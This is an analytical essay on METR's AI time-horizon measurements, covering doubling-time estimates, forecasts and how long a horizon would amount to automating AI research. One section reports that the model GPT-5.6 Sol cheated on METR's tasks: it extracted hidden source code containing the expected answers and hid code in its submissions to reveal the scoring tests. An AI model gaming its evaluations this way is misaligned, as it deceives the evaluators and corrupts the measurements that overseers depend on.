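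A month-long research project usually contains both kinds of work. The date when the 50% horizon reaches a month is therefore best read as the date when agents can do some of these projects under supervision, particularly those with a clear score. That date is too early for handing over research that nobody will check closely. For that research, the 80% horizon is a better guide, though it is still a lenient standard.

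### Why 99% horizons are hardly measurable

METR estimates that measuring the 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, whereas version 1.1 has 228 tasks in total. So many are necessary because an agent that fails 3% of the time has a 40% chance of passing 30 out of 30 tasks, which makes a perfect record on 30 tasks weak evidence that an agent is 99% reliable. On 300 tasks, even an agent that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of passing them all.

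The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them have broken scoring or unfair instructions, a perfect agent gets 98%, and the measured 99% horizon of every model is zero. The tasks would need to be diverse, because a narrow set might leave out the kind of task that the agent fails at in practice. With current agents, they would also need to be very short. According to METR, short tasks are harder to design, and it is harder to time people on them reliably.

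The remaining option is to extrapolate from the middle of the curve, but the result depends on the formula used. The Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, but Ord found that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is one twentieth as long. If horizons double every 4.3 months, that difference equals more than a year and a half of growth. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seems more plausible before considering the data, but calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

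## Estimating how fast the horizon doubles

METR's estimates of the doubling time of the 50% horizon range from about three to seven months. Most of the spread comes from which years an estimate covers, and some from which tasks METR used.

### From horizons to a doubling time

METR plots the horizon of each frontier model against the date on which its developer announced it, then fits a straight line. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so every doubling takes up the same height and growth with a constant doubling time appears as a straight line:

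log₂ H = a + b × d

- H is the model's 50% horizon.
- d is its release date, counted in days from some starting day.
- a sets the height of the line.
- b is the slope, in doublings per day.

The doubling time is 1/b. Kwa and colleagues used ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Their slope b was about 0.00483 doublings per day, which gives a doubling time of 207 days. At 1.76 doublings a year, horizons grew by a factor of 2^1.76, or about 3.4, each year.

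Two models are enough to roughly estimate the doubling time. On version 1.1 of the suite, the first GPT-4, from March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has one of 320 minutes. That is a 91-fold increase, or 6.5 doublings, in 986 days, which works out to 151 days per doubling.

METR's least-squares line through the record-setting models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days. It is steeper than a line joining the two end points because horizons grew little at first (a November 2023 version of GPT-4 reached 3.6 minutes) and quickly later, so the early points lie below the joining line and some later ones lie above it.

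Least squares weights every model equally, although the newest horizons are the least certain. When Kwa and colleagues gave the models unequal weights, the trend hardly changed. Replacing release dates with estimated training dates also changed their results little. A constant delay between training and release would shift every point by the same amount and leave the slope unchanged, so the choice of date would affect the slope only if the delay had changed over the years.

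### The estimates since 2025

The table gives METR's main estimates up to January 2026, with the yearly growth that each implies.

| Source | Task suite | Models since | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 1.0 | 2019 | 207 days | 166–240 | 3.4× |
| Kwa and colleagues | 1.0, without the tasks under a minute | 2023 | 172 days | not given | 4.4× |
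| METR, January 2026 | 1.0 | 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 | 3.6× |
| METR, January 2026 | 1.1, with 1.0 figures for models before 2023 | 2019 | 196 days | not given | 3.6× |
| METR, January 2026 | 1.0 | 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 | 4.6× |
| METR, January 2026 | 1.1 | 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 | 6.9× |
| METR, January 2026 | 1.0 | 2024 | 109 days | not given | 10× |
| METR, January 2026 | 1.1 | 2024 | 89 days | not given | 17× |

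In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days), or tenfold growth a year. This is shorter than January's estimate of 131 days for models since 2023 but longer than the 89 days for models since 2024. The 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months, or about 64 to 149 days, contains both January estimates. It is proportionally wider than the interval for the January estimate since 2023, with an upper end 2.3 times its lower end compared with 1.5 times, even though METR now had tasks of up to 200 hours.

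### The start year and the choice of models

On both versions of the suite, a later start date gives a shorter doubling time, partly because the horizon grew little in the months after GPT-4. Starting the two-model calculation from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 instead of the March version removes eight months but almost no growth, which shortens the doubling time from 151 days to 116. Someone who chooses the start year after seeing the chart can therefore exclude the slow period and get a shorter doubling time.

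A later start also leaves fewer models. Kwa and colleagues had seven frontier models when they used only 2024 and 2025, and said they had low confidence in the result. Estimates of the doubling time for 2024 alone vary by a factor of two. Kwa and colleagues got 143 days with their full task suite and about three months in exploratory work that left out the shortest tasks. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimates about 185 days for 2024 and about 135 days for 2025 up to August.

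METR wrote its tasks of under a minute because of this instability. The exploratory trend covered only two years and about five doublings. The short tasks extended it back to 2019, and the older models fell close to the recent trend when it was extrapolated backward.

Some evidence suggests that growth sped up around 2024. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for a break in trend on several measures of AI capability and found acceleration on three. A fourth showed none, but its data began only about a year before reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), so the test could easily have missed a break. The three that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up where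 answers are harder to check.

METR fits the line only to frontier models so that the release of a small, cheap model doesn't slow the forecast for the best agents. Of the 33 models with version 1.0 estimates in January 2026, METR counted 17 as state of the art at release. It had used 12 in its 2025 paper, and the newer models are probably why the estimated doubling time on the version 1.0 suite fell from 207 days to 196.

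Selecting only record-setting models favors those whose horizons METR happens to overestimate and may exclude those whose horizons it underestimates. This probably raises the whole trend line and, because the errors are larger for recent models, also makes its slope a little too steep.

### The task suite

When METR moved from version 1.0 to 1.1, the horizons of early models fell and those of recent ones rose, so the trend line since 2023 became steeper. On version 1.0, the first GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 289 minutes, which gives a doubling time of 172 days. The same calculation on version 1.1 gives 151 days.

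The doubling time estimated from data since 2019 stayed at 196 days. GPT-4 lies near the middle of this longer series, where a point has little influence on the slope, and METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which determine the early end of the line. The points fit a straight line slightly less well than before.

Using a different benchmark can change the estimate much more. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repairs to open-source software, and got a doubling time of around 70 days, about half the 143 days they got from their own tasks for 2024 models. They think part of the gap comes from how the human times were obtained. For SWE-bench Verified, annotators estimated how long each repair would take an engineer already familiar with the code. Their estimates for the easiest repairs average 3.9 minutes, but METR's contractors took 33 minutes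 on the four they tried. For repairs estimated at one to four hours, the contractors' times were close to the estimates.

Understating the length of only the short tasks makes weak models look weaker than they are. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and over 6 minutes on METR's tasks, while o1's horizon was slightly longer on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's tasks. This made the trend between the two models too steep on SWE-bench Verified. ErnestScribbler could not rule out the same kind of error in METR's own data.

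The way METR turns an agent's results into a horizon matters less. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), reasonable alternative curves reduce recent horizons by at most 35%. That is 0.6 of the 7.7 doublings between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and it would raise the doubling time by about 9% if the older estimates stayed the same. Growth was steeper when Kwa and colleagues gave partial credit instead of scoring each task as a pass or fail, but they think this method overstates recent models' horizons, because it is easier to score half marks on most tasks than to match a human half the time.

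### What the interval covers

METR calculates its interval for the doubling time with the same bootstrap it uses for the intervals for single models. Each time METR redraws the tasks and runs, it recalculates every model's horizon and fits a new line. The middle 95% of the resulting doubling times form the interval.

The uncertainty in the 2025 doubling time is only about ±19%, because a sample of unusually easy or hard tasks shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope much.

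The interval shows how much the doubling time might have differed if METR had drawn other tasks from the same source. It keeps the set of models fixed, which matters most for short windows with few models. It also assumes human times are exact, which ErnestScribbler found matters little for the doubling time. It can't account for a change in how METR selects tasks.

The switch to version 1.1 was such a change, and it lowered the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The new estimate is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but that interval covers the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks. METR kept 155 of the old 170 tasks, some of them revised, so the two estimates should have been closer. The difference between them is therefore a better indication of how much the suite matters than either interval.

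### The shape of the curve

A doubling time assumes exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues also tried a linear curve, which adds the same number of minutes every year, and a hyperbolic one, which rises to infinity at a finite date, but both fitted badly. The exponential curve had an R² of at least 0.96, so it accounts for at least 96% of the variation in log horizons.

Simple versions of the other two curves show why they fail. A straight line from GPT-2's two seconds in 2019 to o3's 110 minutes in 2025 rises by about 18 minutes a year. It would give the first GPT-4 a horizon of over an hour, but the measured horizon was about five minutes. On the simplest hyperbola, the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date and doubles each time the time left until that date halves. The horizon grew about 3,300-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and o3, so the time left would have had to shrink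 by the same factor, and the curve would have reached infinity less than a day after o3's release.

That comparison rules out only extreme shapes. Kwa and colleagues considered a double exponential, in which the doubling time itself shrinks steadily. With the right settings it is almost identical to an ordinary exponential, so it can always fit at least about as well. They decided against it because, with only 12 models, extra parameters were more likely to fit noise than to improve predictions. Moss, using the newer data, concluded that METR's results aren't enough to distinguish between trajectories. A good exponential fit is therefore weak evidence against gradual acceleration.

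Growth that eventually levels off is just as hard to exclude. A logistic curve for the horizon itself, with a ceiling K, can be written in terms of E, the value that pure exponential growth would have reached by the same date:

H = E / (1 + E/K)

While E is far below K, the denominator is nearly 1 and the two curves are almost identical. Suppose the true horizon follows the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 hours. When the exponential reaches 1 hour, the logistic curve is 1% below it, and at 10 hours it is 9% below. Both gaps are much smaller than the error in a single measurement, which is often a factor of two in either direction. The gap reaches a factor of two only when the exponential reaches 100 hours, and by then the true horizon is 50 hours, already half the ceiling.

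Data from before that point can't show whether the ceiling is 100 hours or 1,000 hours, or whether there is one. A logistic curve fitted to those data will still have a ceiling, but measurement noise will largely determine its value. Kwa and colleagues therefore said it was essentially impossible to predict from their data whether or when growth would level off.

### Whether the scale is even

A constant doubling time means steady progress only if each doubling of task length is an equal step in capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has this property. Claims that AI is improving exponentially or slowing down require an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. Lewis thinks existing measures track something related to capability but distort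 it, so a small rise in a benchmark score could be a large gain in capability, or the reverse. These measures can still usually show which of two models is better.

For example, Nguyen and Fithian found a flat range in METR's own tasks, between 2 and 30 minutes. A model needs little improvement to cross this range, but crossing it counts as nearly four doublings.

The growth rate also depends on how one defines the horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human baseliners, which is the length where the two success curves cross. On this definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. If both curves are logistic and keep their slopes, the new doubling time is

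D × (1 − β_human / β_model)

where D is the doubling time of the 50% horizon. With a human slope 72% as steep as the models' slope, 6.8 months becomes 1.9. The same progress by the same models then produces two straight lines with very different slopes. (The human curve is itself doubtful, since METR's payment scheme encouraged people to give up early on hard tasks.)

A forecast of when the 50% horizon will reach 167 hours doesn't need an even scale, because it predicts the horizon itself. Extrapolating the trend can give the date if the pattern continues. Moore's law predicted the number of transistors on a chip for decades, even though doubling the transistors did not make a chip twice as useful. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use release dates to calculate the horizons, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding rather than a product of the method.

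I think this reply works for dates but not for statements about how fast AI is improving.

An uneven scale can make steady improvement look like acceleration. Frontier models were crossing the flat range on METR's tasks in 2023 and 2024, when growth seemed to speed up, so the tasks may explain part of the speed-up, but probably not all of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the flat range in February 2025, with a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. That is a doubling every 113 days, still much faster than the long-run trend, though an estimate from two models is rough.

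## How models released since 2025 compared with the trend

METR published its trend in March 2025 with two growth rates. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, July 2025) summarises them as a doubling of the time horizon every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. The time horizons of record-setting models have since grown much faster than the seven-month rate. On the newer task suites, all of these models also came out above the four-month rate, but the measurements are too uncertain to say by how much.

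### Predicted and measured horizons

The best model when METR published its paper was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Kwa and colleagues estimated its time horizon at about 50 minutes. The long-run trend line gives about 49 minutes for the same month, if we work back from the paper's mid-2029 date for a one-month horizon at 207 days per doubling. Predictions therefore differ little whether they start from the model or from the trend line.

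Starting from 50 minutes in February 2025, a time horizon that doubled every seven months would have reached 2.7 hours by February 2026, and one that doubled every four months would have reached 6.7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The four-month prediction is inside that interval, while the seven-month prediction is about half its lower bound. Growing from 50 minutes to 12 hours in a year means doubling about every 3.1 months.

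The table shows the same comparison for the models that set a record on METR's tasks. Horizons are in hours, and the predictions are based on the number of whole months since February 2025.

| Model | Released | Suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Seven-month prediction | Four-month prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.8–2.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.2–3.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
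| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8–3.9 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.1–4.7 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.4–6.9 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 1.8–21.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 1.1 | 5.3 | 2.8–12.2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 1.1 | 6.6 | – | 2.2 | 4.7 |
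| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1.1 | 12.0 | 5.3–66 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 1.1 | at least 16 | – | 3.3 | 9.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | by November 2026 | TH2 | about 40 | – | 6.7 | 32 |

The last row is the least certain. Its 40-hour figure is a conversion of the "work week" that Faisal relays from The Information, and its date is the month METR published its results. The model came out earlier, so the predictions for its actual release date would be lower.

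The version 1.1 figures for o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 predate METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Even if they were 20% lower, all four would be above the four-month prediction.

### When the seven-month rate stopped fitting

For most of 2025, the measurements could not show which of the two rates fit better, because every version 1.0 interval in the table contains both predictions. In November 2025, the slower rate seemed to fit better. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out seven months after o3, and the record horizon had less than doubled in that time. METR first estimated the new model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and described it as on-trend.

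Claude Opus 4.5 came out the same month with a horizon of nearly five hours. That was more than twice what a seven-month doubling time predicted, but the confidence interval ran from under two hours to 21 hours, so the estimate was only weak evidence that the model was above the trend.

The evidence became much stronger in January 2026, when METR remeasured the models on version 1.1 of its task suite. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, and the lower end rose. The seven-month prediction is now below the interval of every model in the table that has an interval on version 1.1. The four-month prediction is within the intervals of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and just below o3's.

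Some of this improvement comes from mixing results from two versions of the task suite, since the 50-minute starting point is from version 1.0. On version 1.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes, which raises every prediction by a fifth. The seven-month predictions still fall below all the intervals, though the one for o3 is only just below. A uniform error in the human times, like the one ErnestScribbler examined, would not make the slower rate fit either, because it would also shift the starting point.

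The intervals are not independent tests, however, because all the models attempted the same tasks.

Claude Opus 4.6 has the longest horizon for which METR gave both an estimate and an interval on this suite, and METR has checked that estimate in the most detail. In METR's March 2026 note, correcting for noise in the human times lowers the estimate to between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, depending on the curve. Leaving out the public tasks as well lowers it to between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. METR warns against relying heavily on these numbers because the noise correction is very uncertain.

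Even the lowest of these estimates is nearly twice what a seven-month doubling time predicts. But it is below the 6.7 hours that a four-month doubling time predicts, so measurement choices alone could explain the apparent lead over the faster rate. Starting from 50 minutes, the bottom of the original interval, 5.3 hours, implies a doubling every 4.5 months, and the top implies one every 1.9 months.

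Cotra gives simpler evidence that does not depend on where a fitted curve crosses 50%. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably, which would be surprisingly good if its horizon were 2.7 hours.

### Predicting later models from earlier ones

Starting from one model gives that model a lot of influence. A backtest avoids this by fitting a line to all the early models and then checking it against the later ones. On version 1.1, nine models set a record between March 2023, when the first GPT-4 came out, and February 2025. A least-squares line through their horizons doubles about every 160 days, or a little over five months. Extending it gives these predictions:

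| Model | Predicted, hours | Measured, hours | Measured ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.7 | 12.0 | 4.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3.5 | at least 16 | at least 4.5 |

The line's doubling time is shorter than seven months, but it predicts about the same horizons because it starts lower. It passes through 36 minutes in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured horizon was 60 minutes.

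Most of the error had appeared by the release of o3 in April 2025, and the rest came with the models of early 2026. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the measured horizons stayed a little under three times the predictions, so they were growing at about the old pace. A forecast updated after o3 with the old growth rate would have been fairly accurate until the end of 2025.

The flat range that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks does not explain why the trend line was too low. The models used to fit the line were crossing that range, so their rate of horizon growth should have overestimated later growth, but later growth was even faster.

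A line fitted to more recent data has been more accurate. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5.3 hours, METR's January 2026 estimate of 131 days per doubling predicts 7.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, 10.8 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and 36 hours by the date of METR's November results. The predictions for the two named models are too low, though 7.8 hours is well inside Claude Opus 4.6's interval. The 36-hour prediction is close to the reported work week.

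The estimated growth rate has also held steady. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, October 2026), a study of whether companies will build software instead of buying it, puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days.

### How dated forecasts fared

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 135 days. His estimate has held up well as a forecast. Starting from GPT-5's 3.6 hours on version 1.1, it gives 6.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which measured 5.3, and 9.1 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which measured 12.

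GPT-5 also prompted an argument about a much steeper forecast, the superexponential trend in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the comments on tdo's post, β-redex pointed out that this trend put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. β-redex did not see how any model that year could reach eight times GPT-5's horizon.

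None of the models reached an 80% horizon of four hours. GPT-5.2 had one of 55 minutes, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes the following April. β-redex guessed that GPT-5 would be the biggest release of the year, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both beat it within about four months.

Forecasts for the end of 2026 were mostly too low. In late 2025, when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max held the record at 2 hours 42 minutes, METR's staff gave a rough median forecast of just over 20 hours and a 29% chance of 32 hours or more. At least one reader thought this forecast was far above trend.

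Cotra's forecast of 14 January 2026 was similar, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours, a median of 24 and an 80th percentile of around 40. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, so counting from its release, these forecasts correspond to doubling times of roughly eight, six and four and a half months. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach 49 hours by the end of December. Cotra therefore gave less than a 20% chance to growth that fast, which METR had already raised as a possibility in 2025.

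By 5 March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra considered this much too conservative and guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. A 12-hour horizon that doubled every three and a half months would reach about 100 hours by then.

The November results suggest that this revision went too far. A horizon of 40 hours is well above January's median, but it is at January's 80th percentile and well short of 100 hours. Reaching 100 hours by the end of the year would take another 1.3 doublings in six weeks. On a logarithmic scale, the January median has so far missed by less than the March guess. The comparison is not quite fair to the March guess, which concerned tasks like those in METR's existing suite. The TH2 tasks include more open-ended work, which may be harder for agents than its length suggests.

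Cotra had given a lot of weight to one noisy measurement, while also saying that the 12-hour figure should not be taken literally. Measurement noise also makes it hard to judge forecasts for individual models. In an informal Twitter poll before METR released its results, the average guess was 7.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.7 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. METR's estimates were 12 hours and 6.5 hours, respectively. The poll ranked the two models in the opposite order from METR, but both average guesses were within a factor of about 1.5 of METR's estimates, which is smaller than the usual measurement error.

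A forecast of slower growth has not come true so far. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing spending. The November estimate by Kinniment and colleagues is still equivalent to tenfold growth a year, but the interval is wide enough that growth could have slowed moderately. The forecast also covers 2027, which has not yet begun.

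### Models below the trend

Most new models do not set a record. GPT-5.3-Codex, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came out in February or March 2026 with horizons of 5.7 to 6.5 hours, about half as long as Claude Opus 4.6's. These horizons are roughly twice those predicted by a seven-month doubling time (2.7 hours for February and 3.0 for March) but shorter than those predicted by a four-month doubling time (6.7 and 7.9 hours).

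The gap is larger for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a horizon of 58 minutes in November 2025, compared with the two hours predicted by a seven-month doubling time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached almost the same horizon on the same task suite nine months earlier.

The trend concerns the best available model, so none of this counts against it. But this does show that the record time horizon can grow faster than the time horizons of any one company's models. By METR's standard scoring, the time horizon of OpenAI's models rose from 3.6 hours with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 11.3 hours with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, which is one doubling every six months.

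METR's results page is also an incomplete record of the most capable models. METR says it has limited capacity and gives priority to evaluations that inform risk assessments. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Results can also come late. METR did not post a horizon for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, until the following February.

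Leaving out a model can only make the measured record too low or delay its rise. METR also publishes a horizon only when it has an estimate it considers reliable, and reliable estimates are hardest to get for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian note that the chart's point-by-point updates ended with Claude Mythos Preview.

### The disputed horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

A single time horizon estimate can mean little at this level, as GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to score it.

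The horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon, hours | 95% interval, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| Leave out the runs | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| Count as success | over 270 | – |

The predicted time horizon for June 2026 is 13.3 hours with a four-month doubling time and 4.1 hours with a seven-month doubling time. The standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gives an estimate slightly below the four-month prediction, while the other two methods give estimates far above it. Counting cheating as success overstates what the model can do, but counting it as failure may understate it, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving out the runs avoids both problems but removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so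 the interval for that estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Because METR used the trend to interpret this model, the model can't also serve as evidence that the trend held.

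## Which horizon would amount to automating AI research

The target horizon is the least settled of the four choices in a forecast. Proposals range from 40 hours to three years of work, and some forecasters doubt that any finite length would be enough. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of automation, since agents that speed up researchers need a shorter horizon than agents that replace them.

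The table shows how far away the main targets are. It starts from GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of one work week, interpreted here as a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and assumes the 80% horizon is a fifth as long. A work-year is 12 work-months, or about 2,000 hours.

| Target | Hours | What it would mark | Doublings left at 50% | Doublings left at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work week | 40 | Agents take on enough work to speed up research noticeably | 0 | 2.3 |
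| Work-month | 167 | Agents carry out a typical research project | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Work-year | 2,000 | A company could do without its human software engineers | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| Three work-years | 6,000 | The same, on a more demanding view | 7.2 | 9.6 |

At the same success rate, the shortest and longest targets are more than seven doublings apart. Reasonable changes to METR's curve fitting moved recent horizons by only about 0.6 of a doubling, so the choice of target matters far more than the choice of fitting method.

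### A work week

The argument for a target of tens of hours is that people could then hand over whole pieces of research work. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview recorded in September 2025, the METR researcher gave 40 hours as a rough heuristic. He thought it at least plausible that people could efficiently delegate weeks of work to AI at that length, which could speed up AI progress quite a bit.

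Rein became less confident in this threshold after METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers believed that AI tools had made them faster, but the tools slowed them down by about 20% on average. Rein concluded that people's ability to specify tasks clearly might become the bottleneck, and that automatic scoring might make agents look more capable than they are.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Four of them had a similar threshold in mind, describing progress toward automated research as a move from software tasks of one to two hours to research projects of 40 hours or more.

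If the figure Faisal relays is right, agents have now reached this target, but research is not yet automated. In a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step up from Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR formed that view in September, with limited information from Anthropic. In a fuller assessment published in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. A large speed-up without full automation is roughly what Rein expected at this time horizon, though the comparison is loose because the 40-hour figure is for an OpenAI model and METR's findings are about Anthropic.

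### A work-month

A month is the usual marker because many research projects take at least about that long. METR describes agents that can do challenging months-long research projects as matching human researchers. Kwa and colleagues give two more specific reasons for choosing 167 hours, the number of working hours in a month.

One candidate is Ngo's "1-month AGI" (artificial general intelligence), an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month to do a task. Ngo argued that such a system would exceed human performance at writing large software applications, founding startups and making new scientific discoveries. A one-month horizon on METR's tasks is a narrower achievement, because it requires a 50% success rate at software and research engineering, while Ngo's definition covers every kind of task and requires the AI to beat most experts. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge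 that they are forecasting the narrower achievement, though they think a system that reached it might be quite capable in general.

Their other reason is that new employees start to be useful after about a month. An AI that can work coherently for that long might learn how a company works, as a new employee does, and then take on work that requires inside knowledge. This supports only a rough target of a month, because onboarding can last from a few weeks to more than a year according to the source they cite, a range of at least four doublings.

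A month-long task is also much narrower than a month of someone's job. Suppose an agent is given a program that trains a small language model, a fixed amount of computing time, and the goal of reaching the same accuracy with half the computation. A newcomer might need 167 hours to read the code, reproduce the starting result, try changes, investigate the ones that fail, and combine the ones that work. The task is hard and has many steps that depend on earlier ones, but the instructions give the goal and a program can score the result.

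A researcher employed for the same month does more than this. They may have to choose efficiency as the problem to work on, and realize two weeks later that they chose the wrong problem. They compete with colleagues for computing time, adapt when another team changes the shared code, and convince people that the result is real. Kwa and colleagues list similar differences between their tasks and realistic ones, including other agents, limited resources, changing environments and the lack of automatic scoring. An agent with a one-month horizon could therefore do many projects, but a researcher would still have to define them first.

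### A work-year or more

The AI Futures Project built its forecasts around a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group used METR's time horizons to estimate how capable an AI would have to be to reach this point. Each forecaster chose a required horizon, and the group's model calculated when AI would reach it.

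Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, originally set a median requirement of three years at 80% reliability. Such a long requirement makes sense because, under the definition, the company has no engineers left to do the tasks that agents fail at, so agents have to handle the longest and hardest work as well as the typical work. METR's tasks are also tidier than a company's own, so a forecaster may want to add a margin.

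In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the required horizon to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. This removed 1.6 doublings, which would bring the milestone forward by about six months if growth were steadily exponential at Kokotajlo's estimated doubling time of four months. Kokotajlo's median date moved by about a year and a half, from late 2029 to mid-2028, because of both this change and a shorter doubling time.

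The revision shows how little data there is to determine the target. Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured 80% horizon of just over an hour, about 1,700 times shorter than the new requirement. Forecasters can't use measurements at that length to determine whether an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one year or three. Kokotajlo presumably reasoned that if a model with such a short horizon was already this useful, full automation would need a shorter horizon than previously thought. That inference is sensible, but it means the same model changed both the trend in horizons and the horizon required for automation.

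### Newcomers and expert teams

METR bases its time horizons on how long tasks take newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers in its software-repair experiment. An AI company's engineers are more like the maintainers. If the same ratio held for long projects, a horizon of 167 hours, or one work-month, would correspond to 9 to 33 hours of a maintainer's work. An agent would need a horizon of 5 to 18 work-months to do what a maintainer does in one month. Kokotajlo's one-year requirement falls within that range, though at a higher success rate.

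The ratio is probably smaller for long projects, because a newcomer has to learn the code only once. Suppose that takes 40 hours, after which the newcomer works as fast as an insider. A one-hour repair then takes the newcomer 41 hours, but an insider's 167-hour project takes 207, only about a quarter longer. Research also depends on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which ideas failed last year and why, so the gap may not close within a month. Still, multiplying a month-long target by 18 would make it too long.

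The horizon can understate what agents contribute to a team that works alongside them. METR gives agents the same limited background as the people it times, but a company can also provide notes and records of past experiments, and an employee can correct an agent halfway through a task. Attempts are also cheap. Rein estimated in 2025 that an agent's attempt at one of METR's longer tasks cost at most a tenth as much as paying a qualified person. An expert team can therefore get a lot of work out of agents whose horizon is far shorter than its projects.

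Measuring tasks by how long newcomers take overstates how close an agent is to replacing an experienced employee, though it can understate how much the agent helps one. A target for full automation concerns replacement, so the overstatement matters more here and is a reason to set the target above a work-month.

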